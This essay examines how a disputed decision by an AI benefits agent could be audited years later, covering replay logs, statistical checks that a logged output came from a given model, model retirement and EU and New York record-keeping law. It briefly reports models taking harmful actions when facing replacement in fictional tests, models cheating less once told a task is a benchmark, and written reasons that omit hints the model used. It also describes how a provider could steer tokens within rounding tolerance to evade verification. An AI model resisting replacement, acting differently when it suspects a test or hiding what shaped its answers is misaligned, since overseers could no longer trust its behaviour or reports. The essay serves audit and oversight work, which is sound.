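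Personal data are a harder problem because the record that makes a replay possible contains the claimant's medical history, earnings and identity. Chronicle removes secrets and sensitive values before it stores anything. This protects people if the archive leaks, but the stored input then differs from the one the model received. If the recorder replaces every name with a placeholder, an auditor can no longer test whether the claimant's name affected the decision, as names affected the models' reasoning about job candidates.

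Storing only a hash of each tool result doesn't solve this, because the auditor can't give the model a hash in place of the result. The auditor can use the hash to check a copy of the registry entry, but only if someone else kept one. At its ordinary settings, NovaFabric stores some tool results only as hashes and can't use them in a replay. It stores full prompts and responses at every setting, including "minimal", so an agency could hold a lot of sensitive text and still lack a result it needs. The next prompt may include the result, but the agent's code may have shortened it first.

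Encryption is a better compromise, because an authorized auditor can reverse it. NovaFabric has an experimental option that detects personal details and encrypts them with a separate key for each person. Destroying a person's key makes their details unreadable without altering the signed record, and a legal hold prevents the software from destroying the key. The agency could keep each claimant's key for as long as retention rules allow. However, the option doesn't cover all file types, and it can encrypt only the details the software recognizes. A detailed account of an unusual workplace accident may identify the claimant even without a name or claim number.

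## Statistical tests: what an inexact replay can show

Even if the agency kept a complete record of the claim, an auditor with a different type of GPU may find that the replayed text departs from the log, for example at the 40th token. The auditor can still score the logged text with the archived model, without generating anything new, to check whether that model would plausibly have produced it. Repeated runs show how often the system would have refused the claim, and runs with one fact changed show whether that fact mattered.

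### Checking the logged text in one pass

The auditor gives the archived model the original input followed by the logged output, as a single text. The model calculates logits for all positions together, and the auditor looks up how probable each logged token was, given everything before it.

The input at every position comes from the log, so one flipped token doesn't change the rest, as it would in an ordinary replay. If rounding favors "have" over "know" at token 40, the model still receives the logged word before it scores token 41. A log of 10,000 tokens therefore gives the auditor 10,000 useful comparisons instead of one early mismatch. The check is also quick, because a GPU works more efficiently on many tokens at once. *DiFR* puts its speed at three to five times that of generating text.

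The logits won't match those from 2035 exactly, so the auditor needs a rule for how much difference to accept. One approach uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. In the earlier two-token example, "refused" had a probability of 62% and so a surprisal of 0.47 nats, while "approved" had 0.97. A model that samples at random will sometimes pick unlikely tokens, so what matters is whether the total surprisal is higher than the model's own probabilities predict. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses this score:

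standardized surprisal = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the logged token at position t, Hₜ is its expected value and σₜ² is its variance. Suppose the expected total surprisal of a refusal letter is 150 nats, with a standard deviation of 12. A logged letter with a total of 210 nats scores (210 − 150)/12 = 5, and the archived model would very rarely produce a letter with a score that high.

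The check gets stronger if the agency logs more than the text.

| Logged item | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Token numbers | The exact choices, since different tokens can sometimes spell the same words |
| Temperature and other sampling rules | The probabilities from which the engine drew |
| The highest probabilities at some positions | A comparison that is informative even where the tokens match |
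| Seed and sampling code | The token that the engine should have drawn |
| Fingerprints of values inside the model | Evidence about the calculation from only a few tokens |

### What the seed adds

Without a seed, many different letters would count as plausible, so a provider could cheat. For example, it could save money by running a 4-bit copy of the model, with each weight rounded to four bits instead of 16. In *DiFR*'s experiments, tests based on average surprisal did little better than chance at detecting such a copy once its temperature was adjusted so that its average surprisal matched the real model's.

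A saved seed removes most of this room. When an engine samples by adding noise Gᵢ to each token's score, the auditor can regenerate the noise from the seed and find the token v that should have won. If the log contains a different token c, the auditor calculates how far behind it was:

gap = (z_v + T·G_v) − (z_c + T·G_c)

In the two-token example, "refused" has a logit of 2.0 and "approved" has 1.5. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.20 and 0.72. The totals are then 2.20 and 2.22, so the engine should have approved the claim. If the log contains a refusal, rounding in BF16 could easily explain it, because the gap is only 0.02 nats. A gap of 2 nats would need another explanation. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the auditor can do this check without a seed.

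*DiFR* tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. The honest runs used A100 or H200 GPUs, singly or in groups of four, and over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the gaps separated the 4-bit copy from the honest runs at an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Subtler changes, such as storing the attention cache in an 8-bit format, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A slightly altered model often matches the original on more than 95% of tokens, so most positions give little evidence.

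One refusal letter may therefore be long enough to expose a 4-bit model but not a subtler change. To detect a subtler change, the auditor would need the agent's full reasoning or several claims. *DiFR* also warns that a test on a large batch gives a result for the whole batch, not for each text in it.

An average can also hide a forged word. If someone changed "approved" to "refused" in an otherwise genuine log, the average gap over 10,000 tokens would barely change, but the gap at that word would probably be very large. The auditor should therefore check the largest gaps as well as the average. *DiFR* likewise found that rare faults were easier to detect with scores that gave more weight to large gaps.

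Different hardware makes the test less sensitive. For the mixture-of-experts model, combining honest runs from both GPU types widened the normal range so much that the standard score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. The score could reliably detect that change when the checker used the same GPU type, GPU count and engine as the provider. Hardware from 2050 might widen the range further. To measure the new range, the auditor needs some output known to be genuine, such as the answers to test prompts that the agency saved in 2035 for its restart tests, along with the prompts themselves.

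The agency also shouldn't be free to choose the seed. Otherwise, it could try seeds until the model refused the claim, and the log would still pass every check. A fixed rule, such as taking the seed from a hash of the claim number, would leave only one valid draw per claim.

### Fingerprints of the calculation

The operator can also save evidence of what happened inside the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least, while small values can cancel to exactly zero on one machine but not on another. Each record takes up 258 bytes, so a claim with 10,000 generated tokens needs about 81 kilobytes. The auditor recalculates the values in one pass and counts how many have a different exponent, along with smaller differences in their digits.

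When Ong and colleagues changed only the GPU type, the GPU count or the attention kernel, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. With a different model, at least 125 did. When they added hidden instructions to the prompt, including one to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, at least 67 differed. With the limit set at 38, the test made no errors. They chose their limits after looking at the honest runs, so the lack of false alarms on those runs isn't surprising. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works.

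The test also rejected genuine BF16 output when the check ran in FP32, so the auditor has to use the original number format. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and light retraining to be much harder to detect, and they found only a small margin between BF16 and an 8-bit format. If the agency retrains its model every month, these fingerprints might not distinguish June's version from July's. *DiFR* proposes a more compact fingerprint made of random combinations of the model's internal values, which detected a 4-bit copy from two tokens.

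Unlike a file hash, a matching fingerprint is evidence that someone ran the logged text through the right weights, but it doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. As *DiFR* points out, a provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and save fingerprints that match perfectly. The seed check can detect this, because a refusal written by hand would seldom contain the tokens that the seed requires.

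*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model that Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, trained partly on text generated by untrusted outside computers. Checking a text with TOPLOC could be up to 100 times faster than generating it. The company could also check only a random sample, because operators who didn't know which outputs it would choose had a reason to be honest about all of them. A benefits agency also doesn't know which claims someone will audit in 2050, but a penalty 15 years away is a weaker deterrent.

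### What a deliberate cheat could hide

All these tests accept some difference, and a dishonest operator could try to stay within it. Badash and colleagues object that methods such as TOPLOC lack formal guarantees, and that a malicious provider might use the tolerance to make harmful changes too small to notice. For example, the agency's software could look for near-ties between tokens and always pick the one more likely to lead to a refusal, and each choice would look like rounding.

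*IMMACULATE* (2026) offers a partial reply by arguing that different weights shift the logits systematically, while the same weights on another machine produce only numerical noise. A changed model should therefore become easier to detect as the auditor checks more tokens. This argument works for a cheaper or retrained model, but not when only a few tokens are steered.

*TAO* (2025) sets tighter limits, based on the rounding errors measured for each operation on four types of GPU. For language models, these errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst case. None of the attacks designed for the study got past the limits, although a better attack might.

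*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes attacks that evade detection by staying within the tolerance. They require solving an optimization problem for each request, which is hard to do while a customer waits for an answer. The paper calls this difficulty a practical mitigation, not a guarantee, and recommends FP32 as the minimum precision for checking. The time limit would hardly restrain a benefits agency, where nobody would notice an extra hour on a claim. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) doesn't claim to detect such changes and treats anything within its error budget as noise.

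For a single decision, I think the objection of Badash and colleagues holds.

Deliberate steering would be harder to hide across thousands of decisions. Rounding error alone should resolve near-ties between tokens toward approval about as often as toward refusal, so a log in which nearly all the mismatches with the replay favored refusal would be suspicious. However, working out which tokens favor refusal would take many extra runs.

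Exact re-execution avoids the problem because it allows no tolerance. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output also avoids it. *Sable* (2026) describes such a proof for bit-exact inference, in which the verifier rejects a proof for the wrong weights before doing any heavy computation. Older systems were far too slow for routine use. Ong and colleagues estimate that one of them, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to produce a proof for 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights.

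### Comparing many decisions at once

An auditor may also suspect that the agency's supplier quietly sent some claims to a cheaper model. The auditor can check for this with identity tests, which compare groups of outputs.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether answers from two different sets, collected using the same prompts, are less alike than answers from the same set. With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with compressed weights or watermarked output. It also detected a model more than half the time after a single round of retraining on 1,000 examples, but it was much worse at distinguishing FP16 from full precision. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, 11 gave different outputs from the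 published weights.

Ordinary logs don't contain ten answers to the same claim, so the agency would have to generate ten answers to each test prompt in 2035. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) suggests a method that takes less computation and identifies models by how often they give each one-token answer to trivial questions. An archivist could use either set of answers to check that a model still behaves the same way after moving it to a new engine.

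*API-TAIL* needs only one answer per prompt, so it suits ordinary logs better. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, to allow for unrecorded settings, then counts the answers whose standardized surprisal is still above 3. On 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When another model had written about 20 of 200 answers, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. Versions of two older tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, detected nothing in the same comparison.

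The worst result came in one setting where *API-TAIL* never detected answers from the previous release of the claimed model, even with 400 answers. A supplier that was slow to upgrade could therefore escape notice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test from Gao and colleagues on unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test doesn't certify faithful service, because it covers only the sampled prompts.

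### Running the claim again

Suppose the auditor runs the original claim 100 times with different seeds, and the model refuses it every time. If the true approval rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the approval rate is below about 3%. With fewer runs, unanimous refusals show much less.

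| Runs, all ending in refusal | Upper bound on the approval rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Khatchadourian makes a similar point with a system that gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

A hundred refusals show that the claimant wasn't just unlucky with the random draw. They don't show that the refusal was correct, since a model that misreads a rule may do so every time, or that the log is genuine, since someone could have forged a refusal that the model would have given anyway. The bound applies only to the system as the auditor runs it. If a new engine has shifted the probabilities, the approval rate in 2035 may have been different.

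Suppose that all 100 runs end in approval, although the log contains a refusal. The log may still be genuine, because people tend to complain about unlucky draws. If the agency handled a million strong claims and each had a 1% chance of refusal, the system would have wrongly refused about 10,000 people, and many of them might ask for an audit. The seed can help because the one-pass check shows whether the original draw should have led to the refusal.

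The auditor should also compare the steps the agent took to reach its decision. In one of Khatchadourian's synthetic cases, all three runs quarantined a trade with a negative price, but only one called the tool that refers a case to a human. For a benefit claimant, that difference could determine whether anyone looked at the file before the refusal went out.

### Changing one fact

With the weights, the auditor can test how the system would have treated the same person at a different address. The auditor changes the address, keeps everything else the same and compares the refusal rates. A log can't show this, and comparing the claimant with people who lived elsewhere doesn't settle the question, because their claims differ in other ways too. The ability to run such tests is the strongest reason to keep weights as well as logs. The agency could run some of them in 2035, but it wouldn't know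 which facts people would dispute 15 years later.

Suppose the model refuses the original claim in 120 of 200 runs and the same claim with a different address in 90 of 200. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25 points, so the address probably mattered. If the auditor tries 20 edits that have no real effect, about one will look significant at the 5% level, so a surprising result needs checking with a fresh set of runs. A real effect may also be legitimate. For example, the eligibility rules may treat older claimants differently, in which case the model should respond to age.

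The one-pass check can't replace these runs. The model wrote the logged reasoning in response to the original file, so it has to write new reasoning for the edited one.

Some edits create a claimant who couldn't exist. If the auditor changes the claimant's age from 52 to 30 but leaves in 31 years of work history, the model may refuse the claim because the file looks fraudulent. Shortening the work history makes the file believable, but then two facts have changed, and either could explain the result. An address is easier to change, although the medical notes may mention a clinic near the old one.

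These comparisons matter because, as in the résumé test, a model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an Anthropic experiment that gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The article also cites later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Some of those explanations may therefore be more faithful than the percentages suggest.

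Changing the address shows how much it affects the decision, whether or not the model mentions it, but not why. The model might have treated the address as a sign of ethnicity or of how far the claimant lived from suitable work. The auditor would need further edits to tell these explanations apart.

### Whether the model can recognize an audit

Models sometimes recognize tests and behave differently in them. An unedited replay that also supplies the original date and tool results avoids this problem, because the model receives the same tokens as in 2035 and nothing in them can reveal the audit. If something in the original file made the model suspect a test, the replay will reproduce that suspicion too, as it should.

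An edited replay can lose this protection, because an inconsistent detail may look to the model like part of a test. The auditor may also find it hard to tell whether this has happened. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests of frontier models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

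Models seem to suspect they are being tested less often in ordinary work than in staged tests. Exame reports that OpenAI looked for this suspicion in six models and found it in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled sessions from real use of its coding agent. A lightly edited benefit claim would probably seem more like ordinary work than a staged test does.

But even a small edit can have a large effect. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt Claude Fable 5.2 into cheating. Adding one sentence to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the findings very tentative. If a clumsy edit had a similar effect on the benefits agent, the auditor might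 see more careful decisions than the system made in 2035.

Searching the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion would catch only some of these cases. Anthropic has acknowledged that models may recognize tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Looking inside the model can help, but the results are hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company said little about how that awareness changed the model's behavior.

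The auditor can reduce the risk by taking replacement details from real claims of the same year. The auditor can also test for it with an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a different house number on the same street. If this harmless edit also changes the refusal rate, the model is probably reacting to something other than the disputed fact. The auditor should then compare the edit to the disputed fact with the harmless edit instead of with the original file.

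## Records from practice: what providers keep and what the law requires

All of these tests need a working copy of the 2035 model, and often only the company that built it will have one. Companies usually withdraw a hosted model from general use within a year or two. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights after that. The main record-keeping laws in the EU and New York don't require companies to keep weights, and regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models.

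### How long hosted models last

The table shows recent and scheduled model retirements at three companies. The dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, Google's release notes for developers, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies later Google announcements. For the Claude and GPT models, the first date is the one in the model's name, which can be slightly earlier than the public release.

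| Model | First date | Last date | Months | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 | They fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 | They fail |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 | They fail |
| GPT-4o (oldest remaining version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 | They fail |
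| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 16 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 17 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |

If these periods stay typical, a hosted model that refused a claim in 2035 would probably be unavailable by 2037, when an applicant who appealed promptly might still be waiting for a hearing.

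Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized versions, but may give only two weeks for previews. It can shut a model down faster if safety or compliance concerns require it. In practice, OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o on October 14, 2026, three months before the shutdown date.

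The notice period is the agency's last chance to collect evidence from a model it can't keep. It could run its test prompts and any claims already in dispute many times and save the answers, but it can't do this for complaints that nobody has made yet.

Retirement also affects things the agency may think of as its own. OpenAI shuts down a customer's fine-tuned models (versions trained further on the customer's data) along with the model they were built on. It also scheduled its stored prompts feature to end on November 30, 2026. The feature lets developers keep a prompt on OpenAI's servers and refer to it in requests. An agency that logged only the reference and didn't copy the text in time could lose the system prompt it used for past decisions.

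A retired model may remain available elsewhere. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so one of them may still offer a model that Anthropic has withdrawn. OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after it shuts a model down. These options could give an auditor a few more months or years, but neither is guaranteed for 15 years.

### What a model's name refers to

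The log will probably give the name of the model the agency requested. If that name refers to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model, the auditor at least knows which weights to ask for. OpenAI puts dates in its snapshot names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, while Anthropic's newer names, such as claude-opus-5-5, have no date. Providers can still retire dated snapshots. OpenAI listed some for shutdown in July 2026 in an email copied to its forum (*Deprecation notice*).

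An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different model. Google says it switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. An auditor with a log from March would need Google's old release notes to find out which model answered. For a log from the day of a switch, even the notes might not be enough, since Google gives only the date.

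Google also reroutes requests that name a particular version. Since October 8, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. Google announces these changes, but a program that keeps using the old name gets an ordinary answer with no error. Google warns in the Argon announcement that Carbon can use more tokens on reasoning, so the two are different models.

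Google's use of "shutdown" can be confusing. It defines the term as turning a model off completely, so that its address no longer works. Google lists a preview of Gemini 3 Pro as shut down on March 9, 2026, but according to that day's release notes, the old name now points to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For an audit, a failed request is much better than a rerouted one. If a request for the old model name returns an error, the auditor knows the model is missing. If it returns an approval from a newer model, the auditor may conclude that the 2035 system was inconsistent or that someone altered the log. The agency could make a similar mistake in 2035 if it records the name it requested when another model made the decision, so it should also save any model version the provider reports in the response.

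An outside auditor may be refused access even before a provider retires a model. On September 18, 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and said it would keep the models available to them until further notice. Six weeks later, it announced that it would reroute requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. A newly appointed auditor without an old account could have had no access to the models throughout those six weeks.

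Access to the right model no longer guarantees that an auditor can use greedy decoding, which requires setting the temperature to zero. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, and Google deprecated its own in July. Without that setting, an auditor who relies on the hosted service can only compare many random outputs. A more exact check would require the provider to run the model itself or give the auditor the weights.

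### Faults behind an unchanged name

A fault in the serving system can change a snapshot's answers even when the snapshot's name and weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

One bug sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got a long series of degraded answers while others noticed nothing.

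Another fault came from a configuration error on TPUs, Google's AI processors. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer. Unlike a rounding difference, the fault could replace a token that would otherwise have been by far the most likely, so an auditor who didn't know about it could easily suspect tampering.

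The third fault was in the compiler for the TPUs. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Because of the compiler bug, this method sometimes left out the most probable token of all, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after the method, and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5. It suspected Sonnet 4 had the same problem but couldn't reproduce it there, even though the company had the weights, the hardware and the engineers who built the system, and only weeks had passed.

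If the benefits agent had used an affected server and refused a claim because of one of these faults, an auditor who ran the same weights on repaired software might see approval in almost every run. The auditor would reasonably, but wrongly, attribute the refusal to chance in sampling. To find the real cause, they would need the faulty software and compiler, the type of processor and the batch size, or at least a report of the fault.

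The published report helps because it gives dates. The nonsense tokens, for example, affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2. An auditor could check whether a disputed decision was made during the affected period for that model, but not whether the fault affected that particular request. A provider could settle this by recording the server's software version and hardware type with each request and giving the customer that record. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs as well as TPUs, so the model's name alone doesn't identify the kind of processor used.

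Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, which kept them from examining some of the answers they needed to reproduce the faults. A benefits agency would have reason to want the same restriction, and could decide when to show its records to the supplier.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a small, low-cost step that would allow it to make past models available again.

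Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a better one exists. Researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and the company hopes less drastic retirements will make this less likely. Finally, it thinks models might have morally relevant preferences, though it calls this the most speculative reason.

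Anthropic's reasons for keeping model weights don't include checking past decisions, and its choice of other records reflects this. It will also save an interview with each retiring model about its development and use, and a report on its deployment. An auditor would find the inference engine, the compiler and a set of test prompts with their outputs much more useful. Anthropic may well keep some of these for its own purposes, but its promise doesn't include them.

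The promise also doesn't cover customers' prompts and tool results, which the agency has to store itself. If the agency is unsure which weights it is using, it should ask the supplier for a hash of them, because a model's name will do little to identify them after 15 years.

Outsiders may not be able to get access to a preserved model. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but it hasn't promised to run one for a court, a regulator or a claimant. It can keep a retired model running when it wants to, as it has with Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but left it available to paying users of its chat service and to developers on request, and that it intends to grant these requests freely. It chose Opus 3 mainly because users and researchers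 found its character unusually interesting, and it hasn't committed to doing the same for other models. That reason would probably apply less to a model used to sort benefit claims.

The Opus 3 arrangement doesn't guarantee an exact replay either, since Anthropic could move the model to new chips or a new inference engine and still correctly call it Opus 3.

The promise lasts only as long as the company. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it would have to stay in business for 29 years to help with the audit in 2050. If it failed before then, a buyer would have good reason to keep its newer weights, which would be among its most valuable property. But the weights from 2035 might have no commercial value by 2045, and a buyer or liquidator could delete them to save trouble.

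Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes use an escrow agreement, under which a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier goes out of business. A benefits agency could ask for the same arrangement for a model's weights and runtime environment, with a court order as another ground for release. The supplier would probably resist, because each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

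### Other companies and public copies

OpenAI and Google make no similar promise about weights in their retirement schedules. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity implies that it keeps at least some weights after a shutdown, but the offer doesn't specify for how long. Some companies have instead published the weights of older models. In August 2025, for example, xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which it described as its best model of 2024. Anyone could then keep a copy, but the release didn't include the software and hardware xAI had used to serve the model.

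An agency that uses an open-weight model from the start doesn't depend on the developer. It can store the exact files it runs, and an auditor can run them without asking the developer's permission, if the license allows. This is a strong argument for using open weights in decisions that people may dispute years later. If the agency hires another company to run the model, the agency still needs that company's engine and settings to replay a decision.

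The agency should keep its own copy even if the model is on a public site. In August 2024, Runway removed its models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, including the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working. The model survived because it was popular enough that other users had copies and put them back online. A version that one agency had adapted for disability claims would not have that many people interested in it.

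Public copies also prevent the agency from later swapping in a more flattering version, if many institutions hold the same file and have published its hash. The agency could get some of this protection for a private model by publishing the hash of the weights in 2035 and keeping the weights secret.

### The cost of storing and serving a model

A company has to retire old models because running them is expensive, but it can store them cheaply. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

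Take a model of one terabyte, which is about 500 billion weights in a 16-bit format. Suppose storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, which is close to what large cloud companies have charged for ordinary storage. The yearly cost of three copies is:

3 × 1,000 GB × $0.02 × 12 = $720

To serve the model, the company must hold all the weights in GPU memory. Sixteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each would have enough, with a little left over for the requests. If each GPU costs $2.50 an hour, the yearly cost is:

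16 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours = $350,400

Serving the model therefore costs almost 500 times as much as storing three copies of it. Prices vary a lot, but even if storage cost ten times as much as estimated, serving would still cost about 50 times more than storage. A popular model would also need many groups of GPUs, not just one.

An auditor needs the model only while examining a case, so the provider could load the weights when one came up. Renting the same 16 GPUs for a week would cost about $6,700. At these prices, fifteen years of storage and one week of running would cost less than $20,000. The cost of keeping old models in service explains why companies withdraw them from the public, but it's a poor reason to refuse a replay.

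The estimate is too low for exact re-execution in 2050, because the original type of GPU may no longer be available to rent by then. Keeping a few old servers working, and paying engineers to test them, would cost far more than the disks. That cost would still be modest for an agency that decides a million claims a year, and several agencies could share it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for benefits counts as high-risk. Its provider and the authority that uses it must therefore keep certain records.

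Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The records should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and notice substantial changes to it. The Act gives a detailed list of what to record only for remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by their faces. That list includes the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For a benefits agent, the provider has to work out which events are relevant, so a log could comply and still lack the tool results that a replay needs.

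According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data-protection law, say otherwise. A provider that deleted the logs of a January 2035 disability claim in August of that year would at least have met the six-month minimum, though one could argue that a suitable period for such claims is as long as people can challenge them.

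Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and related papers available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under Annex IV of the Act, the documentation should include software versions and a description of the hardware for which the provider designed the system. These would help an engineer rebuild the runtime environment, but the provider has to keep only the descriptions and may delete the weights and the software.

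The ten years start when the system enters service, whatever the date of the decision. If the agency introduced its agent in 2034, the duty would end in 2044, six years before the audit. If it had introduced the agent in 2028 and was still using it to decide claims in 2039, the duty could already have ended, unless a major change had restarted the period.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on December 2, 2027, for systems that the Act treats as high-risk because of how people use them, including those for benefits. They start on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August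 2, 2030. A European benefits agent in 2035 would therefore have to comply regardless of when it was first used.

### What product liability law encourages

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products covers a longer period and gives companies a financial reason to keep evidence. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026.

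Under Article 9, a person who sues for compensation and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask for relevant evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal". The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise. A court could plausibly treat model weights as such evidence, and might let an expert test them under supervision without giving the claimant a copy.

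The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. If an injury takes so long to appear that the person couldn't have sued in time, the limit is 25 years. Suppose a hospital in 2035 used an AI system, sold since 2034, to plan radiation treatment. A patient received too high a dose, and the damage appeared in 2049. The ten-year limit would have passed in 2044, but the patient could still sue until 2059, as long as they did so within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

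The refused disability claim is different because the directive covers death, injury, and damage to health, property and personal data, but not purely financial loss. A claimant who lost only benefit payments could not use it, although other laws might help.

Even in the radiation case, the manufacturer has no explicit duty to keep the model. If it deleted the weights in 2040, they are no longer at its disposal in 2049, and the claimant can't obtain them under Article 9. Lawyers could argue about whether the directive encourages companies to keep or delete old models. A company would want the weights to rebut a presumption if it expected a replay to clear it, but would be better off without them if it expected the replay to support the claim.

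One provision makes deleting a model less attractive. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. A missing model would make proof harder for the claimant, so it could help to trigger the presumption, and the company would then have little evidence to rebut it. I expect this to persuade a careful manufacturer of medical software to archive its models, but not a small company that doubts it will exist in 25 years.

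### New York and an abandoned American rule

New York's RAISE Act covers developers of the most advanced models. As first signed in December 2025, it required large developers to write a safety protocol and keep it for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The bill the legislature had passed also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

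That duty may not have survived. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the changes the governor negotiated with the legislature replaced much of the text with wording from a similar California law. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It lets developers redact sensitive parts of the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Davis Polk.

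The original duty would have helped less than it seems to, because developers would have had to record their safety tests but not keep the models they tested. Even a fully described test can be repeated only if the model still exists. An auditor reviewing one person's benefit claim would also learn little from records of how a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities.

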